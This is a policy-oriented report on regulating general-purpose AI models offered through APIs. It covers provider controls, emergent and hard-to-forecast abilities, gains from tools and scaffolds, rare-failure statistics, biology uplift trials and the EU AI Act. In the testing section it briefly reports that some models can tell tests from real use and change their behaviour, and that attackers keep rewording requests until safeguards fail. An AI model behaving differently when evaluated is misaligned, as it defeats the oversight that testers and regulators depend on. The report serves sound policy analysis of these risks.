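# Regulating AI models whose abilities are not fully known when they are released through APIs

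## How AI models reach users through APIs

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many different tasks, from answering questions to writing software, and that other companies can build into their own products. Most people use these models in a chat window, but much of their use is less visible. For example, a shop's help-desk software or a programmer's editor may send text to a model on another company's computers and get text back. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

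A company trains an AI model, tests it for a while and puts it on sale, and thousands of other companies build on it. Regulators have to deal with the fact that users and researchers then keep discovering abilities that the company's tests missed, some of them dangerous. The European Union, China, several US states and the US federal government have each responded differently, some with duties that apply before a model goes on sale and others with powers to act after it has caused problems. How much any of them can achieve depends a lot on how the model reaches its users.

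### Models, weights and APIs

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems. This generality comes from how the model is trained, which *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with the training of older, task-specific programs. To build a program that scores loan applications, a developer collects past applications and their outcomes and trains the program to reproduce the outcomes. To build a language model, a developer takes an enormous amount of text, hides words in it, and adjusts the model until it predicts the missing words well. This technique is called self-supervision because the correct answers come from the text itself. A model that predicts missing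 words well in all kinds of text ends up with an internal representation of language that is also useful for translating French, summarising contracts and many other tasks for which nobody trained it.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, usually billions of them, called parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and offers it to others, can either publish the weights for anyone to download or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API. Many of those customers are downstream developers, meaning companies or people who build a product on someone else's model.

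*The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) distinguishes publishing a model's weights from offering the model through an API by how much contact the provider and the developer have. Once a developer has downloaded published weights, the two need never deal with each other again. With an API, every input and output passes through the provider's servers for as long as the product runs. The provider keeps control of the model and also supplies the computing power, which may matter just as much to a small company that cannot afford the machines needed to run a large model. The choice between the two routes has little to do with the technology. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E through an API, while Stability AI and RunwayML published Stable Diffusion, a very similar model, for anyone to copy. The two routes can also be combined, as when cloud companies host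 published models on their own machines and rent out access to them.

Providers make APIs easy for developers to use. In June 2020 OpenAI opened its first API, for its language model GPT-3, and described it as a "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). A developer sends a prompt and the model returns a continuation. To get a particular behaviour, the developer puts a few examples into the prompt or pays for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen data. Neither method requires knowing how the model works.

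### What each party can see and stop

Suppose a customer of an online furniture shop types a complaint about a broken chair into the shop's chat window. The shop rents its chat app from a software company, which buys access to a provider's model through a cloud platform that resells it.

Customers see little besides the chat window. They may not know which company's model writes the replies, and they can change only what they type.

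When a customer types a complaint into a company's chat window, the app adds instructions (be polite, never promise more than a certain refund), looks up the order and sends everything to the model's provider with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying account. The app's developer can read and store every message, refuse to pass one on, rewrite an answer before the customer sees it, or switch to another model. Providers also give developers some records. OpenAI's customers, for example, have been able to sort their usage and costs by API key since August 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). But developers cannot open up the model itself. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) argues that API access makes many tests difficult and some impossible, because testers cannot freely alter the model or remove parts of it. Providers also charge by the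 amount of data, which discourages thorough and frequent testing. Küspert and colleagues note that some providers return only the model's output, while others allow extensive fine-tuning.

The cloud platform is the next link in the chain. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, and Amazon's AWS and Google Cloud sell access to Anthropic's. The platform checks the key, measures the traffic, sends the bill and can suspend the account. Whether the platform or the provider holds the text of the complaint, and for how long, depends on their contracts and on whose machines run the model. Some chains also include a consulting firm that resells the model as a "white label" product, under a name other than the provider's, so even the shop may not know whose model it is using.

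The provider has the widest powers. It can screen the incoming text and the reply, log both, look for patterns of misuse across many accounts, cut an account off, and change the model for every customer at once. Measures that limit what users can get from a model are called safeguards. An early one, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), was a filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. OpenAI set it so cautiously that it flagged a good deal of harmless text. But when a shop uses the model to answer a question about a chair, the provider receives only the text and does not learn who wrote it or whether anybody acted on the answer.

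Providers have used their central position to catch offenders. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to find and shut out several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI was defending its business model, but the technical point is still valid. Business customers often want the provider to see less. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI announced a service that runs safety checks without storing the content, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* by the Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026).

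No public authority is part of this chain, so a regulator learns of the complaint, or of ten thousand requests for help with a burglary, only if one of the parties reports it. The parties' knowledge is also split, since the provider knows the model and the shop knows the use. Wang and colleagues show how this split affects liability. Under American product law, a component's supplier is liable for an injury if the component itself was defective, if putting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in putting it there. These rules depend on being able to tell the component from the product. Once a developer has fine-tuned a model and added instructions and data, a court has to reconstruct who changed what and which change led to the injury, making lawsuits long and expensive.

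### Growth since 2020

OpenAI first offered its API in a private beta, a trial for invited customers including the search company Algolia and the discussion site Reddit. Nine months later, in March 2021, OpenAI reported that more than 300 apps and tens of thousands of developers were using the API, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

The traffic figures below are in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. At OpenAI's conference in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had two million developers a week in 2023. A transcript on Coconote has him putting that year's traffic at about 300 million tokens a minute, but Willison (2025), who was in the hall, recorded 200 million in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. According to OpenAI (2025), by the time of the speech four million developers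 had built something with its models, and the API was handling six billion tokens a minute. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute. The two developer counts are not comparable because the first covers a week's activity and the second covers everyone who had ever built anything with the models.

Google's figures are more regular. Google (2025) reported seven billion tokens a minute from customers' direct use of its API in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives ten billion for the fourth quarter and more than 16 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put the number at about 22 billion in July and said more than nine million developers were building on Google's models each month. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported nearly 32 billion in October.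 That is more than a fourfold increase in a year. At the October rate, Google's models process as many words in about eleven seconds as GPT-3 wrote in a whole day in 2021, although Google's number probably includes customers' input as well as the models' output.

Token counts measure traffic, which is a loose guide to how many products or people depend on a model. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents, which are programs in which a model takes many steps towards a goal, use far more tokens than a chat does. Heavy users also account for much of the total. Pichai mentioned nearly 500 cloud customers that had each processed more than a trillion tokens within a year. A fourfold rise in tokens therefore need not mean four times as many products. Still, a model that has been on sale for three months has had time to be built into a lot of software.

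The choice of models has widened too. In 2020 OpenAI's API offered the GPT-3 family. By August 2026 OpenAI's changelog listed three versions of GPT-5.6 alone, named Sol, Terra and Luna, and by the end of September the company was selling GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's announcements from July to October 2026 include Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. An authority that took six months to examine one of these models would probably finish after its successor was released.

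### Models that call other services

Besides receiving requests through APIs, models have begun to send their own requests to outside services.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it do more, a developer lists in each request the functions it may use, called tools, such as looking up an order, and describes the inputs each one needs. To use a tool, the model returns a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model continues from there. A connector links the model in the same way to an entire outside service, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

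In October 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside applications. Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* mentions demonstrations with the design programs Canva and Figma, and TechInformed lists Spotify and the property site Zillow among the partners. A year later OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a Japanese-language recap of that year's conference, put the audience for such applications at 1.2 billion users. The blog 赛博禅心 reports that a change made the same day lets an event in a connected service start an automated task without anyone typing a request.

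Connecting a model to other software can let it carry out tasks it could otherwise only explain. For example, the computer-use tool described in OpenAI's documentation lets a model click, type, scroll and inspect screenshots. An insurer might have a thirty-year-old claims system with no API. Without the tool, a model can explain to an employee how to enter a claim. With it, a small program that has no claims-handling logic of its own sends the model a screenshot of the claims system, the model returns an instruction to click at a certain point, and the program clicks and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the form is complete and submitted.

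The same is true of abilities that worry governments more, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is a fairly small model for security work. Paired with CodeMender, a Google agent that repairs code, it finds and fixes vulnerabilities about as well as far bigger models, according to Pichai. Anyone who tested the model without the agent could easily have underrated it. An API provider cannot list every tool that its customers will attach. Cutting off a customer afterwards stops further calls, but it doesn't withdraw an insurance claim that the customer's product has already submitted.

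### Why the list of abilities is incomplete at release

A model's capability profile is the full list of what it can do, including abilities nobody has yet tested or discovered. Before release, providers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do particular things. These evaluations don't reveal the whole profile, partly because of how the model was trained.

Wang and colleagues begin with a program that is easy to test, one that scores loan applications. Its developer sets aside some past applications, runs the finished program on them and counts the errors. The test has an obvious target, it covers the kind of input the program will receive in use, and anyone with the same data can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no such target. Testers pick an ability such as reasoning, write a set of questions, often multiple choice, and infer from the score how well the model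 would do at real work. That inference is often weak because the questions seldom resemble the work, and the tests miss any ability that nobody thought to look for.

A model's abilities are also not fully known at release because its performance depends on how people use it. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools or further training. A model may fail at a task when asked in one way and succeed when asked in another. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough, and it is difficult to know which. The provider's testers have limited time before release, while millions of developers have a commercial reason to keep trying to get more out of the model afterwards.

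OpenAI has openly acknowledged that it releases models before it knows all their abilities. In 2021 it told developers that there were "many new capabilities of GPT‑3 yet to be discovered" and asked for their help in finding them, partly to promote the model. Three years later it made the same admission more soberly, telling the US government that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". A separate body of research examines how far experiments can forecast abilities.

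Even a complete profile of a model's abilities would not settle what harm it will do, because the dangers differ by use. The same model can put unsuitable content in a children's story, invent facts in a legal document and leave security holes in computer code. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone miss most of what matters, and that regulators should focus mainly on uses. This is persuasive for an invented fact in a court filing, since the harm arises from the filing, but less so for the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software, where the ability is itself most of the danger. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by accepting rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold: rules on its use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rules exceed the damage they do.

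### Rules before release and rules after it

Rules before release require a provider to take steps such as running tests, writing documentation or notifying an authority before outsiders can use its model. The strictest form is approval regulation, also called licensing, under which a provider needs a public authority's permission to release a model. Rules after release govern models already in use and include duties to report incidents, liability in court for damage, and orders to repair a model or withdraw it from use. A provider can also withdraw a model voluntarily.

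A rule that applies before release has to specify which models it covers before anyone fully knows their abilities. Legislators often use a compute threshold, which covers models whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. This is attractive because a provider can estimate the number before training begins and an authority can check it. But it is a crude measure of danger. Wang and colleagues point out that capable models trained with little computation can fall below the threshold, while a harmless climate model might exceed it. These rules usually aim to cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, and that level keeps changing.

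Rules that apply after release can rest on evidence of what a model has actually done, but they face different difficulties. Courts generally hold a company liable only for harm that it could have foreseen, and the maker of a tool with thousands of uses can reasonably argue that it did not foresee any particular one. The law does not hold the inventors of the telephone liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Remedies after the fact also come too late when the damage is catastrophic or permanent. An order to repair or withdraw a model works only if someone can still carry it out, which depends on how the provider released the model.

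### Release options and what a provider can undo

In 2019 OpenAI chose a staged release for GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, because it feared the model might also write phishing emails or false news stories. A staged release generally means giving a model to a small group first and widening access in steps. For GPT-2, OpenAI published a small version, watched what people did with it, and published larger ones later. Watching users could not stop others from building the model themselves. According to a Wired report that beSpacific's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) reproduces, two recent master's graduates recreated the software before OpenAI had released the original. OpenAI then published the full model, saying that awareness of the risks had grown and that it had seen no evidence of misuse.

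A year later, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and sold access through an API. It gave three reasons, listing money first: the income would pay for its research, small firms could not have run so large a model themselves, and an API would let the company respond to misuse that it could not predict. The decision was therefore partly commercial, but OpenAI also used the API to control how the model was used. It reviewed every application before it went live, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. Open-ended applications, which let a user generate large amounts of text on any subject, worried the company most. It cut off developers whose products were used for harassment, spam or deception. Reviewing every product is feasible with 300 apps, but it seems impractical for the nine million developers who now use Google's models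 each month.

The main options differ in who can use the model and in how much the provider can take back.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the provider can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The provider's own staff and systems | Almost everything: it can retrain or delete the model, and no customer loses a product | What its staff have already done with the model, or a theft of the weights |
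| Staged release through an API | A chosen group, then wider circles | It can halt the widening, correct faults between steps, or close access | Whatever the first users have already obtained |
| Open API | Anyone who accepts the terms and pays | It can add safeguards, suspend accounts, and replace or withdraw the model for everyone | Answers already given, actions already taken through tools, and imitations by competitors |
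| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | It can improve the next version and stop hosting this one | Every copy already downloaded, including those from which users have stripped the safeguards |

MuZero, a model from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, is an example of internal use. DeepMind published research papers and an outline of the code but, when Küspert and colleagues wrote in 2023, had not released the model itself. A provider that keeps a model internal keeps control of it, but outsiders can't use the model to discover abilities that the company's own testers miss.

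Under an open API, the provider can in principle withdraw a model in minutes, but every product built on the model then stops working too, as the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed in 2026. Withdrawal is also limited because, as Küspert and colleagues observe, competitors often imitate a model first available through an API and publish the imitation, which the original provider cannot control.

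Engler, by contrast, would require providers to give downstream developers the model itself, with its documentation, for uses such as hiring, medicine, education and finance. The company that makes decisions about patients or job applicants could then test its whole product as much as it liked, and the law could hold it fully responsible. A real drawback of APIs is that the party closest to the harm has the least access to the model. But if a developer has its own copy, the provider cannot recall it when a dangerous ability is discovered later. Engler also concedes that his proposal does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse and probably makes it slightly worse. Choosing between the two approaches means weighing the developer's ability to examine its own product against the provider's ability to recall the model.

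A company can release different models in different ways. In July 2026 Google was training its Gemini 4 models in-house and selling the Gemini Flash models through its API. When it announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, it at first gave access only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, Rijo reports. Google also publishes the weights of a smaller model family, Gemma. People had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times by July, and Google cannot recall those copies.

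## Experiments on predicting what a model can do

Developers can forecast a language model's loss very well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and it is higher when the model gives less probability to the word that comes next. When a developer adds computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, so a company can train a few small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one. But customers and regulators care about what a model can do, such as add up an invoice or break into a company's network. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how far anyone can forecast such abilities.

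### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gives three examples of abilities that appeared abruptly while the loss fell smoothly. The first is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the problems right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have predicted scores near zero for the larger ones. The second example is DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every version with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The third is a family of program-writing models from Google. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem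 hardly changed as the model grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size.

A model's loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly, because the loss is an average over an enormous range of text, of which addition problems are a tiny part. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. They also point out that predictable loss makes a large investment look safe, so companies build models whose particular abilities they cannot foresee.

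Ganguli and colleagues also give an example of users finding unexpected abilities in a finished product. AI Dungeon was a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. They listed more than twenty cases, with the amount of training computation at which each ability had appeared. These amounts ranged from about 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations, for adding eight-digit numbers with written working, to 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, for a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They warned that the amounts are not fixed, since better training data can make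 an ability appear at a smaller scale. A compute threshold therefore cannot mark the point at which any given ability appears.

Word in Context also shows that experts can misread a failure. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but was trained with about eight times as much computation, later scored well above chance. Developers can misjudge techniques in the same way. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not beat ordinary prompting until models were trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so a developer who tried it only on small models would have discarded it.

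### The dispute over scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

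| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the final score from almost nothing to 11%. A smaller improvement, from 0.8 to 0.95, raises it to 60%. The model has improved steadily, but the graph of its scores looks like a sudden breakthrough. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.6% chance of success on each problem will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 problems, and so appear to lack the ability altogether.

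To test this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and with many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that two of its 39 scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One rule requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks or none on a multiple-choice question. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

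Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still at chance. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps in score, because it did not let anyone predict when the score would start to rise, and because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is itself a step function, because the score on a question changes from zero to one when the right option becomes the most probable.

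Later experiments partly support both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, at different levels of loss. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain point, whether it was measured by ordinary accuracy or by two continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, again under a continuous measure, which suggests that whether a model of a given size picks up a skill can depend partly on luck. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, the choice of scoring rule explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. Researchers have since seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on single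 examples and in models' internal workings during training.

An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for judging misuse risk, because someone who gets nine of ten steps right can still fail at the whole task. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful because it shows that accuracy on the separate steps can give early warning while the overall score is still near zero, provided that testers know what the steps are and measure them.

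### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that making abilities predictable by improving the scoring rules is difficult, even if those rules cause much of the trouble. They followed each step in the calculation of scores for five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. The calculation begins with the probability that the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this probability tracked training computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After the next step, which compares the right answer with the other listed options, only about 40% of the questions showed such a close relationship. Converting the result into right-or-wrong marks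 weakened the relationship further.

Scores become harder to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong answer 2%, and so get the question right. A larger model might give them 6% and 7%, and so get the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure that the 2023 paper had used to make jumps disappear, did not restore the lost predictability.

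In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance fell as models grew, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The pattern for the same task could also differ between research groups. CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, gave an uneven curve in one group's experiments and a smooth one in another's. Many of these models were tiny by today's standards, and the percentage might be different for frontier models. But developers make such forecasts from small models because large ones are expensive.

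Forecasting methods have since improved. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming that scores follow a particular curve. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the standard curve, and it also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. It still needs a test for each task and some results to start from, so it cannot predict untested abilities.

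Other researchers forecast the progress of the whole field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale and extends the trend. A forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then set new records. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, checked six forecasting methods against the records of 38 models. They then predicted scores for the beginning of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Their forecast depended heavily on elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model. They expected 54% from agents that had received little elicitation and 87% from the best agents.

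Trends in dangerous abilities have been less steady. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability by the length of task, in human experts' time, that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because its tests included only six tasks of eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

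### Gains after release

A forecast for a newly trained model can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because people find better ways to use it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They looked up how well a model performs with an added technique, then estimated how much more training computation its developer would have needed to match that performance without the technique. If the developer would have needed five times as much as the model actually used, the technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of five.

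For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation. Teaching the model to use the tools cost about 0.1% of the original training. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold would, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Some make the model more expensive to run.

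| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Browsing the web to answer questions | Over 13 on one test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Having copies of the model divide up the work as an agent | Over 10 on one coding test | None | About 80 times |
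| Writing 100 answers and submitting the best-rated one | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. Most of the improvements also help only with a particular kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with all kinds. More importantly, only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can afford to add tools to one, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety margin when judging whether a model is fit for release.

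The effect persists in newer models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for instance by having it write a plan first. GAIA tests general office-style work that involves browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if attempts that a software fault may have spoiled are counted as failures instead of being excluded. GPT-5.5 varied by only about 6 points. One scaffold came with slightly different tools, which may account for part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

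A stronger model can also improve a weaker one that is already on sale. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini raised its own accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points by writing a scaffold for itself. Scaffolds written by stronger models raised it by up to 31 points. Releasing a new model may therefore change what earlier models can do, long after they were last tested.

The simplest way to improve a model's performance is to let it work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports on hacking tests with different limits on the number of tokens a model may use. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could complete tasks that take about four hours. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than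 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Longer runs help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares seven tests and finds that the usual limits on computation lead to ability being understated considerably in advanced mathematics and hacking, but much less in answering health questions or in software engineering. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. A model can check in the same way whether an attack on a computer has succeeded.

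Finally, the provider may change the model. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer version under the same name. The newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

### What a clean test can rule out

Because of all this, a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

A related problem arises with things a model does only rarely, such as giving dangerous instructions it normally refuses to give. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests and it never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of almost exactly 3/10,000. This is the "rule of three": after *n* tests without a failure,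 testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

At a rate of 3 failures in 10,000 requests, a model would fail 30,000 times in 100 million requests. The true number may be far lower, because the rule gives only an upper limit. But even a model that fails once in 100,000 requests, which has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, would fail about 1,000 times in 100 million requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million, testers would need 300 million tests without a failure.

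The calculation also depends on assumptions that favour the tester. The test requests must be a random sample of the requests the model will receive in use, and each must be independent of the others. The testers must notice every failure, and the model, its safeguards and its attached tools must stay the same. People who want to misuse a model break the first assumption on purpose, because they keep rewording a request until something works and then share what they find. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

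*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting rare harmful answers from a limited number of tests. The method estimates how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Most requests have a probability close to zero, but a few are riskier, and the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. The researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Using 900 requests, they tried to predict the risk of the worst request among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when the harm is serious. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, so it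 accounts for the larger number of requests in use but not for attackers who devise new kinds of requests.

### When good scores do not carry over to the laboratory

So far, tests have mostly erred by failing to detect things that models can do. But they can also make a model look more useful to a would-be attacker than it is. The best evidence of this comes from biology, where researchers have measured what happens when beginners use AI models both at a computer and in a laboratory.

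*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on a set of computer-based biology tests from about 5% to more than 17%. The one exception was a virology test with long written answers, where people with and without AI did about equally well.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the providers' safety filters switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from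 a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and some practice with AI models, but nobody told them which materials to use or how to operate the equipment.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

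The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Beginners may not know enough to spot such mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because the difficulty lies in handling equipment and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

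The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since more skilled users or models with specialised tools might do better. The trial ended in August 2025, but the paper did not appear until February 2026, by which time providers had released newer models.

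## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever products they end up in. A provider has to test its model, document it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a license to put the model on sale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

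Because tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a provider can do everything the Act requires before release and still sell a dangerous model. Safety therefore depends heavily on the duties that continue after release and on what the Commission can do when something goes wrong.

### Which models the Act covers

All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, and providers of the most capable models have several more. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can produce certain kinds of output, such as text or images. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* thought companies could easily check whether their models qualified.

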